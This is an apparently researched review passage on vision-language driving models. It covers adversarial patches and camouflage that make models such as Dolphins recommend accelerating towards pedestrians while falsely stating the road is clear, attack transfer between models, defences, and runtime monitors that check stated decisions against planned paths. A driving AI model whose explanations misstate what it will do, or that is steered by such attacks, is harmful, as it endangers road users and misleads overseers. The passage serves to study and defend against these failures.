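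In one scene, the car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing, and the pattern is on a bus shelter. In the other, the pattern is on a billboard beside a highway that has a concrete barrier along its right edge. The models recommended an unsafe action in 4 to 6 per cent of frames without a pattern. When a pattern was present, they recommended the attackers' chosen action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 74 to 76 per cent of frames.

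The text usually changed along with the recommendation. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92 per cent of frames without the pattern. With the pattern, it mentioned the pedestrian in 21 per cent and wrote fluently that the road ahead was clear. Fernandez and colleagues had designed the patterns to produce both a wrong action and a false reason for it, so the results don't show how often the text and the recommendation would change together under other attacks.

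LeapVAD's output still mentioned a pedestrian in 48 per cent of the attacked crosswalk frames but recommended the unsafe action in 68 per cent. These figures total 116 per cent, so the output must have done both in at least 16 per cent of frames. Some of these mentions may have been denials, however, because the keyword search would also count "no pedestrian".

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered the whole body of a simulated car with a pattern. They had white-box access to Dolphins and, like Fernandez and colleagues, did not make a physical version. The camouflage succeeded on 78 per cent of questions about planning, 56 per cent about prediction and 28 per cent about perception. A model might therefore describe a scene correctly and still recommend the wrong action, but the paper reports success by type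 of question and does not show whether both happen in the same scene.

The camera looked down on the car at angles between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, much more steeply than a camera in a following car would. The attack succeeded less often as the angle became flatter and when the distance grew from 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate on a real road could therefore be much lower than 78 per cent.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a physical test in which two small robot vehicles drove three routes on a purpose-built track, with and without printed patches stuck on a stop sign and a stationary vehicle. The robot vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them. The paper reports this as a fall of 61 per cent for "real AD vehicles", but it is more precisely a fall of 61 percentage points,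 from 72 to 11 per cent. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. But the test included no runs with a meaningless pattern of the same size, which would have shown whether covering part of the sign was enough to make the runs fail.

The vehicles' control system also limits what the test can show about explanations. Dolphins gave commands in words, such as "keep going straight", and a second language model turned them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The camera images could influence the movement only through those commands, a restriction that Alpamayo's action expert does not have.

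In simulation, the same method had a much smaller effect. Wang and colleagues added faint noise to the camera images of LMDrive, a model that drives in CARLA. Its driving score fell from 49 to 40, and its route completion fell from 59 to 55 per cent. The two tests differ in the model, the strength of the alteration and the definition of completion, so the fall of 61 points is a poor guide to what would happen to other vehicles.

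### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Carmakers seldom reveal which model a car uses, so an attacker will often have to rely on transfer. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested patterns made for each of the same three models on the other two, again in CARLA. They divide the success rate on the new model by the rate on the model the attacker practised on:

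$$T_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, i is the model the pattern was made for, and j is the model under attack. The table gives success rates at the crosswalk, with T in brackets.

| Pattern made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% (0.77) | 62.1% (0.82) |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% (0.73) | 84.4% | 68.5% (0.81) |
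| LeapVAD | 65.2% (0.91) | 72.1% (1.01) | 71.7% |

An attacker who developed a pattern on one model and used it on another would thus keep at least 73 per cent of the success rate. The result given here for LeapVAD's pattern on OmniDrive differs from the 0.85 that Fernandez and colleagues published. Dividing by OmniDrive's rate of 84.4 instead of LeapVAD's 71.7 gives their figure. The highway results contain the same error.

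With the corrected value, attacks transfer best between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, and OmniDrive is the model most exposed to patterns made for the others. This conflicts with the explanation from Fernandez and colleagues. They say that attacks transfer most readily between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use vision encoders based on CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions. They also argue that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it.

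The differences between models may not mean much, because each result rests on five trials. The team's two studies used nearly the same crosswalk test, yet the success rate against OmniDrive was 72 per cent in one and 84 per cent in the other.

There is still good reason to expect shared vision encoders to matter. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, and the language model and planner receive only those numbers. If an alteration makes the encoder's numbers for a crossing pedestrian resemble those for an empty road, every model built on that encoder receives the same corrupted representation of the scene, though each may describe it in its own words. Many developers start from the same few public encoders, which attackers can also download.

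The robot test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues had no access to Dolphins, but they prepared their patches on CLIP, and Dolphins uses a version of CLIP as its encoder. Digital noise prepared in the same way also lowered the scores of models they had never queried. On driving questions, GPT-4o fell from 48 to 34 and MiniGPT-4 from 30 to 27.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that digitally alters driving videos. It uses the public encoder LanguageBind as a stand-in for the target models, to which it has no access. The attack succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't use LanguageBind's encoder (84 to 97 per cent of videos), than on Video-LLaVA, which does (71 to 83 per cent). Dolphins was the least affected, at 46 to 47 per cent.

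The way vulnerability was measured may explain this odd ranking. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared the words in a model's descriptions before and after the attack, so a model that tends to vary its wording would look more vulnerable. They did not test driving. Attacks also don't automatically transfer between models. Kong and colleagues targeted the encoder directly and still report that their camouflage works mainly with white-box access.

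None of these studies tested whether attacks transfer to or from Alpamayo. Its weights are public and developers can distil it into smaller models for cars, so an attacker could develop an attack on the large model and use it against a smaller one. How well the attack would transfer is unknown.

### Defences that researchers have tested

Cleaning up the input is the simplest defence, and it worked better for text than for images. Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrected garbled instructions with fixed rules, such as removing stray symbols and matching misspelt words to a short vocabulary. This cut the attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's explanations from 84 to 43 per cent and added almost no delay. Some of the remaining 43 per cent may be random variation, which cleaning the input can't remove. Teymoorianfard and colleagues note that the method doesn't protect against altered images or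 attackers who adapt to the rules.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard image filters, including blurring and JPEG compression. The best filter reduced the path deviation of about 22 metres by 0.7 metres, which was not statistically significant. They report that filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres in runs where it had been above 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres in runs where it had been below 10 metres. They conclude that developers should adapt the filtering to the severity of the damage.

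Chance could produce the same pattern. If the deviation varies randomly between runs, the runs with the largest deviations will tend to have smaller ones next time, and those with the smallest will tend to have larger ones, even if the filter does nothing. Grouping the runs by the strength of the fog or noise would avoid this.

Waiting for several frames to agree can remove brief errors, but the errors caused by the simulated patterns lasted longer. Fernandez and colleagues checked the models every half second and found six to eight wrong answers in a row, so a rule requiring three to five frames to agree would have accepted the wrong answer. The error lasted about three seconds, during which the car approaching the crosswalk at 30 kilometres per hour would have travelled about 25 metres.

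Fernandez and colleagues also combined the answers of several models. This lowered the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but 58 to 64 per cent of attacks still worked. They see this as evidence that the models share weaknesses, but simple arithmetic predicts a similar result even if they don't. Suppose a pattern misleads each of three models in 60 per cent of frames, independently of the others. The chance that it misleads at least two of them is

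$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

so a majority vote would be wrong in about 65 per cent of frames. Voting helps only when each voter is right more often than not. Adding another camera-based model with the same weakness would therefore do little, whereas a radar that measures the distance to an obstacle wouldn't be affected by a pattern printed on a bus shelter.

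## Training methods that tie the words to the action

Developers can try to make a driving model's text match its planned path by changing the training data, the reward or the design of the network. Filtering the model's inputs or combining several models doesn't change how the text relates to the path. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a red light, with the stop line 20 metres ahead. The model writes "stop for the red light", but its planned path keeps the same speed and puts the car 10 metres past the line after three seconds. The methods developers have tried would handle this mismatch differently, and one would miss it.

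### Several futures for one scene

An ordinary driving dataset pairs each scene with one decision and one path. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, give a short proof that imitating such data doesn't teach a planner to obey the decision. Let x be the scene, c(x) the decision the human or program made there, and P(x, c) the path a planner produces when given decision c. Now define a second planner:

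$$P'(x, c) = P(x, c(x))$$

The planner P' ignores the decision it is given and instead works out the usual decision from the scene. On the training data, it produces the same paths as the planner that follows the given decision, so their error is the same and training doesn't favor either. A planner like P' would stop at most red lights regardless of the text, but if it missed a light, the word "stop" in the text wouldn't make it stop.

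Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, tackled this problem by training the model on several possible paths for the same scene, each paired with a matching instruction. They took moments from drives in the CARLA simulator, kept the other road users on their recorded courses and calculated where the car would go if it sped up, slowed down, changed lane, crossed a stop line or drove at a traffic cone. Because the images were the same for every alternative, the model could only determine the right path from the instruction. These alternatives made up half of the training samples. Some were dangerous, so a switch in the prompt set whether the model should follow every instruction or refuse unsafe ones.

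At the red light, SimLingo would be given the same image once with the instruction "stop" and once with "keep going", and would have to plan a different path for each. Those instructions come from outside the model, but when SimLingo drives, it writes its own commentary before it plans. Its training did not pair the alternative futures with that commentary.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SimLingo follows its own commentary as reliably as it follows outside instructions. Its path followed outside instructions to stop, slow down or speed up in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. When they forced a different decision into the model's commentary, the path followed that decision in only 32 per cent of cases. They sorted paths into four kinds (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate), so a planner that ignored the commentary would have averaged 25 per cent. The commentary had some effect, since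 "accelerate" led to a planned speed 3.1 metres per second higher than "slow down". However, the average difference between "keep speed" and "stop" was only 0.5 metres per second.

Another approach is to improve the source of the explanations used for training. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes them from the internal record of a rule-based planner, including the active constraints and the safety checks it ran. If the planner stopped because of its red-light rule, the label gives that rule as the reason, much as DriveCoT's labels do. The driving VLA then learns to write the explanation followed by the path. But each scene has one explanation and one path, so the proof above still applies, and the VLA could learn to produce both without using the explanation to produce the path.

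### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA's reinforcement learning for Alpamayo starts from the model's own attempts. The model produces several pairs of text and path for the same scene, each pair i receives a reward $r_i$, and training makes a pair more or less likely according to its advantage over the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward with three parts.

| Part | Who or what judges | Basis for the score |
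|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reasoning | A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 | 0 to 5 for how well the text matches a reference explanation in behaviour and cause |
| Agreement | Fixed rules | 1 if the path matches the stated manoeuvre in both speed and steering, otherwise 0 |
| Quality of the path | A formula | Distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion |

Suppose the model makes three attempts at the red light. In the first it writes "stop" and drives on. In the second it writes "stop" and stops. In the third it writes "keep speed, the road is clear" and drives on. The agreement scores are 0, 1 and 1, which average two-thirds, so this part of the reward discourages the first attempt and encourages the other two equally. A model can therefore raise its agreement score by changing either its path or its words so that they match, but here only changing the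 path keeps the car from running the light. The other two parts of the reward have to separate the second attempt from the third, which they can do in training because NVIDIA has a reference explanation and a human driver's path for the scene.

Changing the path to match the text can also be the worse correction. Zhang and colleagues examined MindDrive, a driving VLA whose stated decision often contradicts its path. When the two conflicted on recorded drives, the text was wrong in 71 per cent of cases and the path in 13 per cent, judged against the expert driver's actions. Forcing the path to follow the text would have made most of those plans worse.

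NVIDIA reports a 37 per cent gain in agreement between the words and actions of its half-billion-parameter model. The same experiment shows how each part of the reward affected safety.

| Training | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasoning and agreement | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reward for reasoning, agreement and safety | 0.83 | 3.7% |

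Adding the agreement reward didn't reduce close encounters, which fell clearly only when NVIDIA also penalised unsafe paths.

Mismatches remain after this kind of training. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because the text didn't match the scene. Of the 100 paths with reliable text, 26 didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. They chose scenes for variety, so these are not rates for everyday driving. One possible reason for the mismatches is that NVIDIA's reinforcement learning relies on the backbone's path tokens, not on the action expert's path.

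A reward for agreement also doesn't test whether the text influenced the path, which would require changing the text during training. Foutter and colleagues included a reward that does this, by swapping in other reasoning, among the baselines for their Pinocchio critic.

### Revising the manoeuvre before planning the path

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lets the model correct itself before it plans a path. The model first lists its intended manoeuvres with times, such as "keep speed" from 0 to 6.4 seconds. It then either plans a path straight away or writes a short reflection on what would happen if it followed the list. At the red light, it might write that keeping speed would take the car across the stop line. It would then write a new list, "decelerate" followed by "wait", and plan its path from that.

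The reflection step corrects a wrong intention. In the original example the intention was right and the path was wrong, so reflection would change nothing, and no later step compares the path with the list. The method therefore depends on the path following the list, and there is good evidence that it often does. When Peng and colleagues kept the images the same but replaced the model's list with one taken from the human driver's actual path, the average error of the best of six planned paths fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres.

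Peng and colleagues used this comparison to find training examples. They kept scenes where the model drove badly with its own list and better with the correct one, then used a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to write the reflections. They gave the larger model both lists but instructed it never to reveal that it had the correct one. The driving model therefore learns to reflect from examples written with the answer already available. They tested how much the list affects the path, but not whether the revised list depends on the reflection's content.

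Their results suggest that the reflection itself accounts for only part of the gain. The table shows path errors in metres for models that are not given a route.

| Model | Best of six paths | Average of six paths |
|---|---|---|
| Lists manoeuvres, never reflects | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| The same, trained further on the selected scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reflection switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
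| Counterfactual VLA, chooses when to reflect | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, always reflects | 0.932 | 2.114 |

When reflection was optional, the model used it in 15 per cent of cases. With reflection switched off, the model kept about two-thirds of its improvement on the best path and had a lower average error than when reflection was optional, so much of the benefit apparently came from extra training on difficult scenes. When forced to reflect every time, it drove worse than before the additional training, probably because it started to change lists that were already right.

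Peng and colleagues report up to 17.6 per cent lower error and 20.5 per cent fewer collisions than a model that lists no manoeuvres. Compared with the model in the first row, the collision rate fell from 2.24 to 1.94 per cent after a second round of training. All of these tests were open-loop.

### Making the decision a commitment

Commit2Drive changes what the planner receives. Its language model states one of four speed decisions together with a number, for example "stop within 12 metres" or "slow to 7 metres per second". Zhang and colleagues call this a commitment. A fixed rule, Φ, can read the same kind of decision from any three-second path. If the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, the path counts as stopping. Otherwise a loss or gain of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing or accelerating, and anything else as keeping speed. The ideal is to choose the path

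$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a,\,d}\; \pi_d(d \mid V, L)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\Phi(a) = d]\cdot \pi_g(a \mid V, L, d)$$

where V is the images, L the instruction, $\pi_d$ the probability of decision d, and $\pi_g$ the probability of path a given that decision. The middle term is 1 if the path carries out the decision and 0 if it doesn't, so it would rule out any plan that says "stop" and drives on.

The decision reaches the planner through a lookup table, the Maneuver Bank, which has one learned entry per decision. The network adjusts the entry for the target number and the current speed. Nothing else from the language model's decision passes through this channel, so the channel can't carry extra visual information, unlike Alpamayo's stored text. Commit2Drive's planner still has its own representation of the scene.

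To make the planner use the decision, Zhang and colleagues kept the expert's route and changed the speed along it to match each decision. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, their formulas give a path of about 12 metres for stopping, 25 for slowing, 30 for keeping speed and 33 for accelerating. A planner that ignored the decision would get most of these wrong. They left out alternatives that would hit recorded traffic or break certain traffic rules, so only stopping and slowing would remain at the red light. If the planner drove on after "stop", the training loss would penalise it directly.

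However, nothing enforces the commitment while the car is driving. Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula's middle term with penalties during training, and they describe the resulting consistency as "learned and not guaranteed". The rule Φ could detect any remaining mismatch before the car acts, but they didn't test this use.

| Measure | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Stated decision differs from planned path | 80.1% | 1.8% |
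| The same, counting only whether the car yields | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Stated decision differs from what the car then does | 80.2% | 52.4% |
| Path follows a decision forced on the model | 27–30% | At least 99% |
| Closed-loop driving score | 73.2 (78.0 as published) | 78.5 |
| Time per planning step | 246 ms | 260 ms |

The first three rows come from the same ten simulated routes. MindDrive's figure of 80 per cent exaggerates the danger, because its most common mismatch is between a stated intention to maintain speed and a plan to accelerate. The second row, which groups stopping with slowing, is closer to the red-light example.

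The commitment did not clearly reduce driving quality. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, Commit2Drive scored about the same as MindDrive's published result and better than the researchers' own rerun of MindDrive, though an extra reward for progress may account for part of that lead. SimLingo scored 85, but it was trained on a different dataset. The consistency figures come from a version of Commit2Drive that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and scored 76.5.

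The third row, which matters most to a passenger, shows that in over half of the frames the car's motion under Commit2Drive in the next few seconds didn't match the decision the model had just stated. The method ties each decision to its own plan but doesn't make successive decisions consistent. The model plans again at every step, and a later decision can replace "stop" with "accelerate" before the car has stopped. SimLingo's commentary conflicted with its planned path far more often than Commit2Drive's decisions did, yet on the same routes it conflicted with the car's later motion in only 19 per cent of frames.

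### An obeyed decision can still be wrong

A planner that follows the text closely will also follow its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues gave Commit2Drive's planner the correct decision for each recorded scene, 0.50 per cent of its paths led to a collision. The rate was 1.31 per cent when an earlier version of the model predicted the decisions. A planner trained without the alternative speeds followed the decisions much less closely, and its rates were 1.08 and 1.16 per cent. Following the decision closely therefore reduced collisions considerably when the decision was correct, but not when the model had predicted it.

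Commit2Drive checks its own decisions, but the checks can let unsafe ones through. In training, the researchers could exclude a decision that would hit a pedestrian because they had a recording of what happened next. No such recording exists on the road, so a detected pedestrian may influence the decision but doesn't rule out keeping speed. A detected red light does rule out keeping speed, but slowing is always allowed. A car that slows from 10 to 7 metres per second covers about 25 metres in three seconds, enough to cross a stop line 20 metres ahead. If the model fails to detect the light, it can state "keep speed" and carry that out exactly.

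The commitment also does not include a reason. "Stop within 12 metres" determines the speed, but the car could be stopping for the light, for a pedestrian or because of an error.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) deals with unreliable text by adjusting how strongly the reasoning affects the path while the model plans, leaving the trained driving VLA unchanged. At the red light, strengthening the effect could pull the path towards stopping, while weakening it would help if the model had imagined the light. The paper reports better closed-loop driving than with any fixed strength it compared. But a reader would also need to know the strength at each moment to judge how much the text had mattered.

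### The case for a decision that can be checked

Developers can reply that they can hold a network to its decision to stop without knowing why it made that decision. Yu and colleagues treat the text as a candidate specification, a statement of what the path should do that another program can test. In their sample of reliable texts, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. A mismatch was therefore a useful warning, even though nobody had established what produced the text. NVIDIA also has its model write out its reasoning partly to allow cross-checks during driving.

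Because the decision is readable, engineers can also override it. Zhang and colleagues added two handwritten rules to Commit2Drive, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions, which could replace the language model's decision. The model was not retrained, but its planned path followed the rule's decision in 7,372 of 7,375 steps. The driving score on ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6, but the change was too small, and the routes too few, to show that the rules made driving worse. At the red light, such a rule could replace whatever the language model had written with a decision to stop, provided that the car's perception had detected the light.

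## Checking words against actions while the car drives

Commit2Drive's handwritten rules replace the model's decision before the planner acts on it. A developer can instead leave that decision in place and add a consistency monitor, a kind of runtime monitor that checks the model's text against its path every time the model plans. The monitor extracts the manoeuvre stated in the text and works out which manoeuvre the path carries out. If the two differ, it raises an alarm and hands the car to a fallback, such as braking.

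In the red-light example, the car is 20 metres from the stop line and travelling at 10 metres per second. The monitor would find "stop" in the text and "keep speed" in the path, and raise an alarm. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 12.5 metres, which leaves 7.5 metres, or three-quarters of a second at that speed, for the monitor to finish and the fallback to take over.

### Comparing a sentence with a list of positions

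Yu and colleagues tested three monitors on the 100 text-and-path pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 whose text they had judged reliable. In 26 of these pairs, the path didn't match the text. The simplest monitor uses fixed rules. It turns the text into labels such as "decelerate" by looking up phrases in a dictionary, so it easily fails on unfamiliar wording. It derives labels for the path from speed, acceleration and curvature, and accepts a pair only if every stated manoeuvre appears in the path in the right order.

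The second monitor gives the text and the path's coordinates to another AI model, the judge, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The judge can handle new wording, but curved roads cause the same problem as in Manalu and colleagues' test of "left" and "right". In one example, a car following a bend ended up 35 metres to the left of its initial heading, which could look like a turn. The third monitor therefore uses a detailed map to add the path's distance from the centre of the lane. The car was at most 3.7 metres from the centre, which is still about the width of a lane but no longer looks like a turn.

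The counts of false alarms below follow from the precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matching pairs) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None | 9 | 13 | 2 milliseconds |
| Coordinates only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not timed |
| Coordinates and lane | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not timed |
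| Coordinates and lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 seconds |
| Coordinates and lane | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 seconds |
| Coordinates and lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.1 seconds |

Opus's false alarms fell from 15 to 4 when it had information about the lane. But of the monitors with a measured time, only the fixed rules and Jev, which returns a decision without generating text, would be fast enough at the red light. The fixed rules missed 17 of the 26 mismatches, and Jev wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the matching pairs. The car would have travelled 37 metres before DeepSeek finished. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes such delays as a general problem, because the time a monitor spends diagnosing a fault can allow the collision to happen.

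Yu and colleagues ran the monitors on recorded pairs, so no alarm changed how the car drove. They didn't measure how much warning an alarm would give or whether a fallback would have made the drive safer. The sample included only 26 mismatches, so Opus's true detection rate could plausibly lie between about 60 and 90 per cent.

Some of the errors arose because the monitor lacked the information to check the text. In one pair, the text called for keeping distance from a slow vehicle ahead, and the path accelerated slightly. Human annotators thought the two matched, but the judge had no data on the other vehicle, inferred from the acceleration that the gap was closing, and raised a false alarm. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" was the most common explanation in Feng and colleagues' clips, so this weakness could cause many false alarms in ordinary traffic.

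Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row. Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen on 92 pairs, using plans made a tenth of a second apart. False alarms fell from 16 to 2 among the 67 matching pairs, but the number of mismatches detected also fell, from 22 to 15 out of 25.

### Monitors that need no explanation

For comparison, Yu and colleagues included two monitors that ignore the text. One, SelfOracle, learns to reproduce ordinary camera images and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new one badly, which suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of normal scenes would trigger the alarm. The simulator, AlpaSim, reconstructs each street from a recorded drive, and its images develop visual flaws when the car leaves the recorded path. SelfOracle can therefore detect a bad path from these flaws, an advantage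 it wouldn't have on a real road.

The other monitor, Time Headway, marks out the area the car could reach within two seconds and raises an alarm if another road user is in it. At 10 metres per second, this area is 20 metres long and widens by up to 6 metres on each side, so an oncoming car in the next lane can trigger the alarm. Yu and colleagues consider both monitors simple baselines and acknowledge that better ones might find more unsafe paths without using the text.

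Responsibility-sensitive safety is a more careful way to monitor distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane as

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ until it responds, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 14 metres.

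When the gap gets smaller than this, the rear car has to brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof for single-lane traffic using theorem-proving software. Raising $b_{\max}$ makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the driving more cautious. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe gap in the example would grow to 20 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the parameter values.

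This monitor doesn't depend on the planner's explanations. It needs accurate measurements of the other car, and the proof offers no protection if the sensors miss that car. The gap formula also wouldn't flag a car that runs a red light at an empty junction, whereas a consistency monitor could if the text called for stopping.

Any such monitor needs a backup controller that can take over after an alarm. In the Simplex design, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, the monitor determines when to switch from a capable but untrusted controller to a simple, safe one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, and identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty. The safe controller doesn't have to drive as well as the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled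 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it be simple, verified and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

### A direction monitor that never fired

Monitors of distance and speed aren't designed to detect that a car is about to turn the wrong way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration with Runtime Safety Supervision for Vision-Language-Action Driving*, built a Simplex switch for this error and tested it with LMDrive in the CARLA simulator. If the car is approaching a junction with an instruction to turn left and its last planned point isn't more than 20 degrees to the left, CARLA's rule-based driver takes over for at least a second. A second rule detects a car that applies the throttle without moving. The direction rule compares the path with the route instruction, so it doesn't test whether a model obeys its own explanation.

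The study's main proposal was to rewrite the text that LMDrive receives. "Turn left" and "watch out for pedestrians" become one sentence, in which the car should turn left but first yield to a pedestrian at a stated distance. Li and colleagues combined this narration with the monitor and also tried a conventional monitor that braked hard whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. These are the driving scores for a version of LMDrive with additional training:

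| Setup | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No narration, no monitor | 32.5 |
| Direction monitor | 33.2 |
| Emergency braking | 22.0 |
| Narration | 40.5 |
| Narration and direction monitor | 35.7 |

Neither the direction rule nor the rule for stuck cars raised an alarm in 96 logged runs. With the monitor, LMDrive completed less than half of each route on average, so it was failing in ways that neither rule detected. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well the monitor detects wrong turns.

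The monitor never took over, but its software limited steering and throttle at every step. Li and colleagues conclude that these limits cut short the sharper evasive manoeuvres that LMDrive made with the narration, which would explain the drop from 40.5 to 35.7. The slightly higher score without narration can't be due to detecting wrong turns, because the monitor never took over there either. Emergency braking hurt performance much more, because false alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly until it ran out of time.

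### One real alarm in 560

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous plans are rare. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of dangerous plans but also flags 5 per cent of safe ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0018$$

Of a million plans, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 50,000 of the safe plans, so only about 1 alarm in 560 is real. A car that plans ten times a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average, though many would come in bursts because successive plans are similar.

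The false-alarm rate in this example is close to that of Yu and colleagues' best monitor, which flagged 4 of 74 matching pairs. In their sample, 84 per cent of that monitor's alarms were correct, but only because a quarter of the pairs were mismatched. Waiting for two alarms in a row wouldn't solve the problem. If the rates from the test with Qwen (60 per cent detection and 3 per cent false alarms) applied to dangerous plans, about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. A monitor that detected 90 per cent of dangerous plans could flag only about 1 in 11,000 safe plans if half of its alarms were to be real.

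The fallback therefore has to be safe in the hundreds of cases where nothing is wrong. Hard braking is not, since a car that brakes every few seconds for no reason risks being hit from behind. Asking the model for a new plan or easing off the accelerator would do less harm, but may not be enough when the alarm is real. Yu and colleagues suggest matching the alarm threshold to how disruptive the response is. With the strictest threshold, 77 to 88 per cent of the lane-aware monitor's alarms in their sample were correct, which suits a disruptive fallback, but the monitor detected only 27 to 42 per cent of the mismatches.

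A fallback also needs a way to return control to the main planner. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019), so a car built this way would hardly use its main planner if false alarms were frequent. Developers can also arrange fallbacks in stages. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design with two controllers based on responsibility-sensitive safety, in which the second takes over when the conditions for relying on the first no longer hold.

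Even when braking prevents a crash, the car still has to get moving again. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors built around the same driving planner in CARLA. Braking to keep the distances required by responsibility-sensitive safety raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 64 to 56 per cent. AutoAgent0's own system checks each path against fixed rules before the car follows it. In a separate test, its parts had these effects as the researchers added them one by one:

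| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63% | 0.445 |
| With path checks | 60% | 0.095 |
| With separate checks on perception | 74% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83% | 0.145 |

Path checks prevented most collisions, but when the car rejected a plan, it often had no better one. The separate perception system then found road users that the first system had missed and removed false detections. Compared with stopping, recovery manoeuvres such as steering around an obstacle got more cars to their destination but nearly tripled the collisions. A language model takes seconds to choose these manoeuvres, so they can help a car that has already stopped but not one approaching a red light 20 metres away.

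A fallback that can steer around obstacles is also harder to verify in advance than one that only brakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. For a car, those checks would still depend on correct information about the road.

### When the text and the path are wrong together

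If a model misses a red light, writes "keep speed" and keeps its speed, a consistency monitor accepts the plan. Even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed 2 of the 9 unsafe paths in Yu and colleagues' sample of reliable texts, and 5 of the 15 in a second set chosen from hazardous scenes, because those paths matched their text.

The proportion could well be higher on the road, because the test left out the 50 texts that the annotators had judged unreliable, 7 of which proposed an unsafe manoeuvre. These are the texts most likely to accompany an unsafe path that matches them, and no annotator removes them when the car is in traffic. The annotators also accepted only 16 of 42 texts about changing lanes, compared with 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, so the monitor's reference is less trustworthy when the car has to judge whether a gap is free.

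The text and the path often fail together because both depend on the same backbone. Suppose each fails to account for a pedestrian once in 1,000 scenes. If these failures were independent, both would occur in the same scene about once in a million scenes. If half of them come from an error in the shared backbone, the text and the path fail together about once in 2,000 scenes, 500 times as often. Comparing the two outputs is therefore a much weaker check than comparing two systems with separate sensors and software.

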